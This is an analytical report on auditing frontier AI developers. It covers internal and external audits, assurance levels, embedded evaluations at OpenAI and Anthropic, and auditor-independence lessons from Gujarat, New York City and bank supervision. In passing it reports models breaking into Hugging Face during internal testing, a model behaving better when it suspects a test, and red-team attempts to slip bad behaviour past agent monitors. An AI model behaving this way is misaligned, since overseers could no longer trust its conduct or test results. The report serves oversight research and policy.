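A company can reduce this danger by letting most auditors see only governance documents and having a few specialists examine the rest in a clean room, a closed computer environment from which they cannot copy anything. It can also limit how long they have access and how much they can see, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research read the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If the company still withholds something important, the auditors should explain how that weakens their conclusions.

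Security is sometimes a weak reason to refuse an audit. An audit of the internal-use rule requires logs, approvals, interviews and a digital fingerprint of each model, but the developer doesn't have to hand over the weights, so the need to protect them wouldn't justify refusing it.

### Which developers have it

In 2024, Schuett wrote that, judging from public information, none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function. It is unclear how much has changed since then. We found no public statement by a frontier developer that its internal auditors cover AI safety, though a committee charter or company filing could easily contain one. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Google, Meta and Nvidia presumably have internal auditors, but auditors who check the accounts may never look at a safety framework. The EU code requires signatories to make someone responsible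 for assurance but lets them choose who does the work.

Six companies reached a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes it as including internal audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes internal controls, staff with enough power to oversee models, and a committee of directors that reads the company's progress reports. A company could have all of these without anyone independent checking whether the reports are true.

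The companies later agreed that each would form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The commitment does not specify whom that team reports to. If it reports to management and monitors the models itself, it will be another safety team, and the directors will still need someone to check its work.

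## External audits: access, depth and publication

Directors who don't trust an in-house check can commission an audit from an outside organisation. Outside auditors do not depend on the company's managers for promotion, and they often publish their conclusions, which internal auditors rarely do. But they see only what the company agrees to show them, and the company usually has a say in how much they publish.

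### Four things called an audit

People use the word "audit" for tests of a finished model, compliance reviews, certification of a management system, and embedded assessments. A company can do well in one and badly in another, so when a company says that outsiders have audited it, the kind of audit matters.

Tests are the most common of the four. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), testers typically reach the model through an API, which lets their software send it questions, and never see the company's internal systems. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had outsiders test how well the model could scheme, deceive, hack, plan laboratory work and act alone for long periods, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a similar assessment of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for strategic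 deception, scheming and sabotage. A tester who gets a model to break into a simulated hospital network has shown that the model can do it, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't.

A compliance review compares what a company did with what a law or its own policy requires. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow the law's rules on safety frameworks. In the hospital example, this auditor could look up the framework's limit, the test result and who approved the release, and conclude that the company had broken its own rule. This would not show whether the limit was sensible. A developer whose framework promises very little will pass easily, which gives developers a reason to promise little.

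Certification of a management system is a less direct check on the model. The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had a certificate. The certifier checks that the company has policies, people responsible for them, a procedure for assessing risks and a way to correct mistakes. A certificate therefore suggests that somebody would be responsible for dealing with the hospital test. It doesn't show whether the test was any good, and a well-organised company can still decide to take an unacceptable risk.

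In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company with direct access to its systems, staff and documents. They can find out whether an alarm works, who receives it and whether that person acts on it. These assessments are detailed but usually narrow in scope. An evaluator who spends six weeks studying a company's alignment tests, for example, learns little about whether a thief could copy its model weights.

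### What tests of the finished model miss

Testing a model just before release makes sense if customers are the main source of danger, but much less sense if the model can do damage while the company is still training it or using it in-house. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out three limitations.

The first is timing. Long before its release, a model with bad goals could start running copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the next model's training. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this because it happened much earlier in development.

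Many risks also depend on the company as much as on the model. Suppose two developers use the same model in-house. One monitors everything the model does, but the other forgot to connect the monitor to one research team's servers. Any test of the model would give the same result for both companies, even though the second is in much more danger.

Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better in it. In early 2026 Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour weak evidence. Evaluators inside a company can read records of the model's ordinary work, when it had less reason to suspect a test. This helps, but a model that suspects it is monitored everywhere could still behave better in ordinary work than it would if it thought no one was watching.

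Outside auditors can reduce some of these problems without working inside the company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what it could disclose, and METR then published a joint report. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. This approach covers models that customers have not seen, but METR relied heavily on the companies' own descriptions of their monitoring.

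### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels would distinguish between two auditors who both report no serious problems when one checked far more than the other. A high AAL does not mean that a company is safe, because a thorough auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer is dangerous.

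At AAL-1, the auditor mostly examines one system and relies heavily on information from the company. In the hospital example, the auditor might rerun the hacking test on a copy of the model, but would take the company's word that customers will get the same version. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered this the best current practice in AI and recommended it as a starting point for all frontier developers.

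At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. The information could include governance records and interviews with staff, so the auditor might learn that the head of product had disputed the test result and wanted to launch anyway. Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They warn against judging a company by one well-tested component, since harm can come from how its models, hardware and decision-making interact.

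AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. An auditor at these levels takes progressively less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out deception by the company on anything that matters. To meet that standard, the auditor would need to know that nobody had swapped the model before the test, deleted an unfavourable log or trained a second model on undisclosed servers. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for research on how to do this.

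Higher levels also take more time, from an audit of one system with a fixed end date to continuous verification. Because even a careful conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For instance, a finding that a monitor covered every AI agent in the company would lapse the day a team started running agents that the monitor didn't cover. Brundage and colleagues would also examine governance less often than the technology, as Gomez and colleagues suggest for internal audit.

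The levels are a proposal, and six of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave. These organisations already do this kind of work, so they are not neutral about whether more of it is needed. But that does not undermine the basic point that readers of any audit report should ask what the auditors checked themselves and what they only heard from the company.

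### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get bad behaviour past part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The assessment revealed several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about.

One outsider quickly found things that Anthropic's own staff had missed. It is hard to conclude much more, because the exercise covered only some of the company's monitoring and the number of weaknesses found isn't evidence of how many remain. However, METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also found new weaknesses in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Two exercises are a small sample, but they suggest that a developer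 should expect outsiders to find weaknesses in its monitoring and should doubt its own conclusion that there are none.

Between those exercises, staff from the same two organisations spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. All three visits were short and involved very few people, and none could show how well a company's monitoring works over a year.

### Seven decisions about an embedded assessment

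Industries such as nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing have had on-site inspectors for decades. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, try to work out what on-site inspection should look like for AI, and they divide the problem into seven questions.

What should the evaluators examine? Charnock and colleagues concentrate on risks from a developer's own use of AI and recommend covering at least three areas:

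- Monitoring of internal agents. The evaluators check whether the monitors cover everything important that agents do, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether a person then reviews the flags.
- Security controls and permissions. The evaluators look at what agents can reach, and test whether agents can get around the restrictions.
- Alignment. The evaluators look for behaviour such as deception throughout a model's life, and consider whether today's methods for preventing it will still work on more capable models.

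Good permissions and monitoring can compensate for failures in alignment. If a model turns out to be deceptive, permissions limit what it can reach and monitoring may reveal what it tried to do. Directors who saw only an assessment of alignment would know little about how much damage a misaligned model could do before anyone noticed.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to use a company's infrastructure, talk to its staff and read its documents. For example, an evaluator might read that someone reviews every alert, then hear from an engineer that everyone ignores the alerts from one noisy monitor. With access to the infrastructure, the evaluator can trigger that monitor and see who responds. They propose giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They also want the company to grant further requests by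 default and give reasons when it refuses.

An assessment can be fixed in length, flexible or continuous. It can take place at the developer's invitation, at regular intervals, after particular events or unannounced. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Until a company can manage that, they would accept periodic reviews of flexible length. There is a strong case for a permanent presence, because a company that knows when evaluators are coming can tidy up before they arrive, and evaluators who leave after six weeks can't check whether the company fixed the problems they found.

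The company and its external evaluators should agree in advance on access, information security, and the evaluators' independence and legal protection. Otherwise, they will be negotiating these terms after an evaluator has found something embarrassing.

Public reporting on an external audit can range from nothing, through a statement that the audit took place, to a summary or a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter, covering the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet acted on. Under their proposal, the company may redact sensitive information, narrowly defined, but the evaluators keep editorial control and state whether the redactions matter to their conclusions.

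Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make one senior employee formally accountable for responding to evaluators' findings. If that fails, evaluators with a serious concern should go to the directors or another oversight body, and eventually, for the worst unresolved problems, to the government. As examples of oversight bodies, they mention OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot. They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt and its plan for doing so.

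None of this gives evaluators the power to stop a company from making a mistake, though they can warn the company beforehand and tell the public afterward. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions, or if evaluators lack access and resources.

Developers also have reasonable worries about hosting evaluators. Evaluators on site will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and may uncover something that leads to a lawsuit. Hosting them takes up staff time that could go to safety work. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated projects, limiting what they can take off site, and imposing a cooling-off period before they work for a competitor. Standard contracts and a company liaison would save time. Charnock and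 colleagues also point out that hosting evaluators can be safer than giving them remote access, because a company can better protect sensitive systems in its own offices.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later OpenAI published the areas it wanted outside assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these included giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come from OpenAI's description, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length, and from the assessors.

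| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
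| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings, which it analyses with its own software |

Apollo Research has the largest announced team. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. This is a good way to organise an assessment because a specific claim can turn out to be false, whereas a general review of safety can nearly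 always end with encouraging remarks.

METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI had only a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI has to approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security and confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes it somewhat awkward for OpenAI to refuse much.

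Goodfire fits the category least well. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may be very useful, but it is closer to what a safety team does than to an audit, because the people who help improve a system shouldn't also certify it.

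Funding arrangements also differ, which matters because auditors may go easy on a client who pays them. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses significant free access to their models. Apollo's general policy, set out in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), is to charge a fair market rate and never to accept pay that depends on the result.

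The most important differences concern publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Apollo is further restricted in publishing what it learns in conversation. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from the publication of unverified remarks, but a true remark may never become public if no record supports it.

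Transluce faces a tighter limit because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Dangers from internal use are the main reason to put evaluators inside a company, so the public report will omit the work that outsiders are least able to do themselves. The Safety and Security Committee receives the full findings and can act on them, which is a considerable safeguard. Transluce takes disputes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee.

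### Is it "employee-like access"?

Critics say these pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

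The restrictions on conversation are probably the most damaging. Evaluators can request a document only if they know or suspect it exists, and they often learn of it from someone who wasn't on the original list of contacts. An employee with a serious worry also has to accept that OpenAI will know about the conversation. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers the month before, amid a dispute about contact with METR, so some employees will prefer to keep quiet.

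OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that it will share what it learns with the rest of the industry. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

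This argument has some merit. Outsiders have seldom been able to study a developer's largest training run and choose what to look for. A company that has never hosted evaluators may sensibly start small. Transluce intends to follow its pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, although the details are not settled. The point about standards is weaker, because the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, had already published minimum conditions for credible assessments, and Transluce will use them to document its own.

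The critics are right on the narrow point that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That scope is far too narrow to test all four of the claims Apollo set out to examine, one of which concerns everything that models have done in internal use. Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result.

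Mowshowitz's mixed view seems about right. He welcomes the pilots because the four organisations are credible and the investigations are valuable. But OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, so it looks as though the company is backing away from that pledge.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar pledge shortly before Altman did, and the company has gone further in carrying it out. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier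 models and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

Six METR employees have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

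Anthropic's terms for METR are much closer to what Charnock and colleagues recommend than OpenAI's terms are. The clearest difference is that Anthropic lets its staff talk to evaluators by default, while OpenAI starts with a list of approved contacts. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. This is slightly generous to Anthropic, because METR is there by invitation, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

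METR's publications that autumn show how much the terms can matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, under an older agreement. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

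METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had far more access this time, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public in this report, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October.

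Reviewers who see few secrets give a company little to redact, so the lighter review was not necessarily more open. Despite the redactions, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that material had been redacted, and list in general terms which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much was withheld from them, which they wouldn't know if Anthropic had shown METR less.

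The access also led to a disagreement that a company would probably not have volunteered. Anthropic judged in its August risk report that the danger from AI automating its research was low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if somebody notices when a model reaches it, and the people best placed to notice work for the company that would face the consequences.

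METR's assessment had no power to slow anything down, but NPR reported that it raised concern outside the company about how close developers are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, amid calls for new regulation. METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about how to read much of the redacted evidence, which had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts cannot examine that evidence and argue for a different interpretation. They now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, and whether that is an improvement depends on METR's competence and independence.

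## Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR can disagree with Anthropic in public partly because it takes no money from AI companies. In most other industries, the company being audited pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year if it dislikes the report. This can bias even an honest auditor, who can give the client the benefit of the doubt on every close call and still believe the audit is fair.

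The classic case is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and a harsh audit would have put both at risk. Credit ratings have a similar problem. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

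AI developers can influence evaluators through access to their models as well as through fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in assessments voluntarily, so an evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may not get access to the next model. An evaluator that declines a fee, as Transluce did for its pilot at OpenAI, still faces that pressure.

### Six remedies

Regulators and researchers have proposed several ways to loosen the company's hold on its auditor, and each leaves a gap.

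| Remedy | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company can't shop for a lenient auditor | It can still bribe or befriend the one it gets |
| A common fund | The auditor's fee no longer comes from the client | The client may still choose who earns the fee |
| Rotation | The auditor has less to gain from pleasing a client it will soon lose | A lenient reputation still attracts the next client |
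| Re-checking | A second team may expose a false report | Nobody may punish the auditor |
| Accreditation | Unqualified firms can't take the work | A qualified auditor can still be lenient |
| A public overseer | A body outside the market can inspect, fine or ban auditors | It may lack the staff or the will |

The money for AI audits could come from insurers, regulators, business customers in sensitive industries or a levy on all developers. Brundage and colleagues are most interested in insurers and regulators, but they don't recommend any one funding source because there is little evidence. An insurer wants an accurate estimate of the risk because it loses money if the estimate is wrong. But it pays only up to the policy's limit, so it has much less reason to care about a disaster that would cost far more. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms and a cooling-off period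 for anyone who moves between a developer and an auditor.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on these remedies comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the scheme that Duflo and colleagues studied, each plant hired a private firm to do the audit. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off.

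Gujarat's rules already included several of the remedies in the table. The regulator certified auditors, reviewed them every two years and could decertify those who cheated. Audit team members needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

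Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try something different at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 plants in a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central fund. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
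- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some plants in the old system to find out how truthful ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from boilers, and that 73% had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found that 59% of the plants were above the limit.

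Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers' readings justified. In a separate group of plants under the new system during the same period, the gap was about 5 points. Some false reporting continued there, since particulate readings still clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Several audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the difference can't be due only to better firms joining the new system.

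Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. This pattern is consistent with how the regulator enforced the limits. It seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but when a plant was more than ten times over, it issued a closure warning or had the power cut off in over 70% of cases.

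The size of the reduction is uncertain. Capping the few most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues have good reasons to think those readings were real. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300.

### Which change did the work?

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The 473 plants were too few to test each change separately, and some of the changes would make little sense alone. A flat fee from a fund achieves little if the plant can still pick a lenient auditor. Surprise checks do little to deter lenient auditing if it still wins clients. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

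There are some hints that accuracy pay and re-checks each improved reporting. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no similar rise in the old one. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently re-checked also became more accurate at plants in the old system, presumably because they realised that checks could happen there too. But the researchers didn't randomise either comparison, so other explanations remain possible.

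Anyone who wants Gujarat's results should therefore copy the whole package. The trial doesn't show that the cheapest parts would work alone, and Gujarat had tried accreditation and rotation for years without getting honest reports.

### AI has no agreed pollutant

The engineers in Gujarat could go back to the same pipe, measure the same chemical by the same method and expect a similar number. The most important claims about AI can't be re-checked this way. When METR and Anthropic disagreed over the company's early-warning threshold, no third party could settle the matter by repeating a measurement. Paying AI auditors for accuracy could therefore easily reward them for agreeing with whoever re-checks their work.

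Some parts of an AI audit are easier to repeat than others. A second team could rerun the hospital hacking test on a saved copy of the same model, or check the logs to see whether a monitor was switched on. A company or regulator could also plant a fault and see whether the auditors report it. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not. Planting faults tests auditors' skill more than their honesty, but auditors who know some faults are planted have a reason to report everything they find.

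Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked on the plants in the first year and all did much the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and their organisations specialise, so a lottery might assign experts on deception to judge a test about viruses. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this takes a lot of time. A regulator could choose at random from a short list of qualified evaluators for each type of risk and keep them in place for several years. But if a list had only three names, a developer could guess who might be assigned and try to win their favour in advance.

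The plants in Gujarat also had a regulator to fear, and without it honest audits might not have made them any cleaner.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers AI software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to get an independent auditor to check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the software. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or the product, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

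The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's rate is four-fifths of the men's, so their impact ratio is 0.8. US regulators generally treat anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with very low ratios can comply by publishing them.

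Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search employers' websites as job seekers would in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Fourteen of the audits came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time. Most of the employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the study offers little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues, up to November 2024, found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies.

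### What a missing audit means

Nobody outside the other 373 employers can tell whether they were breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. Applicants and researchers can't see how managers use a score. The law can cover one employer and not another that uses identical software, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that it didn't need an audit.

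Researchers might also find no audit because the employer doesn't use such software, has never heard of the law, or posted the audit where nobody looks. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

A more worrying possibility is that the employer paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Several auditors described such clients to Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people who knew the law well for *Auditing Work* (2024). Employers have a strong incentive to hide a bad impact ratio, because it could help someone win a discrimination case that costs them much more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although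 auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on sale, and perhaps most, would fail that test. We would expect this gap if employers were hiding bad results, but it doesn't prove that they were.

Honest auditors can produce a misleading public record if their clients decide what to publish. New York City has no central collection of audits, and Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, which removed the earlier results. Requiring auditors to send every finished report to the regulator would solve much of this problem without changing who pays them. It wouldn't solve all of it. Gujarat had such a rule, but around 30% of the plants in the trial submitted no audit in a given year.

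### The Comptroller checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law during its first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Some of these concerned the auditors' independence, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

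The 17 are only potential violations, and the law is vague enough that people could honestly disagree about some of them. But all 32 companies had published an audit, so they had made more effort than most. The comparison doesn't cover employers that published none.

The department mostly waited for complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. The city has since passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how such software affects employees.

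### Inspecting the auditors

After the Enron scandal, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a levy, so an audit firm can't punish it by withholding money. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, argued for requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but the reform did not pass.

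PCAOB inspectors review selected audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, and they still regularly find audits in which it did not. The defect rate among all audits is probably lower than the rates they publish, because they pick many audits that look risky. A defect means that the auditor hadn't done enough to know whether the company's accounts were right, not that the accounts were wrong.

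Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could check whether an audit justified the AI Assurance Level claimed for it. It might be even more useful when a developer redacts the evidence behind a report, as Anthropic did with METR's, because the overseer's staff could read that evidence and judge whether it supported the report's conclusions. Those staff would be hard to find, since most people who could review METR's work already work for METR, a similar organisation or a developer.

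### Examiners who stay

Bank supervision, to which Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR, goes further than any of this. Federal regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks for years at a time. A national bank pays for its examiners through fees that the regulator sets, mainly according to the bank's size. The bank can't choose the examiners, cut their pay or remove them. These rules give examiners much of the independence that random assignment and a common fund gave auditors in Gujarat. The regulator can also order the bank to change its practices. METR has none of these protections at Anthropic.

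The main objection is that examiners can be captured, as internal auditors can. Examiners who stay for years depend on the bank's staff for explanations, and some hope to work there later. They can also miss problems. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades made through its London office, although dozens of federal examiners were stationed at the bank. A US Senate investigation found that the bank had told the examiners little about the trades, and that the examiners hadn't followed up on reports that the traders were breaching risk limits.

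Two more objections to government examiners apply particularly to AI. Bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential, so a government examiner at Anthropic under similar rules might never have published a disagreement the way METR did. A government would also struggle to hire qualified people, because developers can pay them far more.

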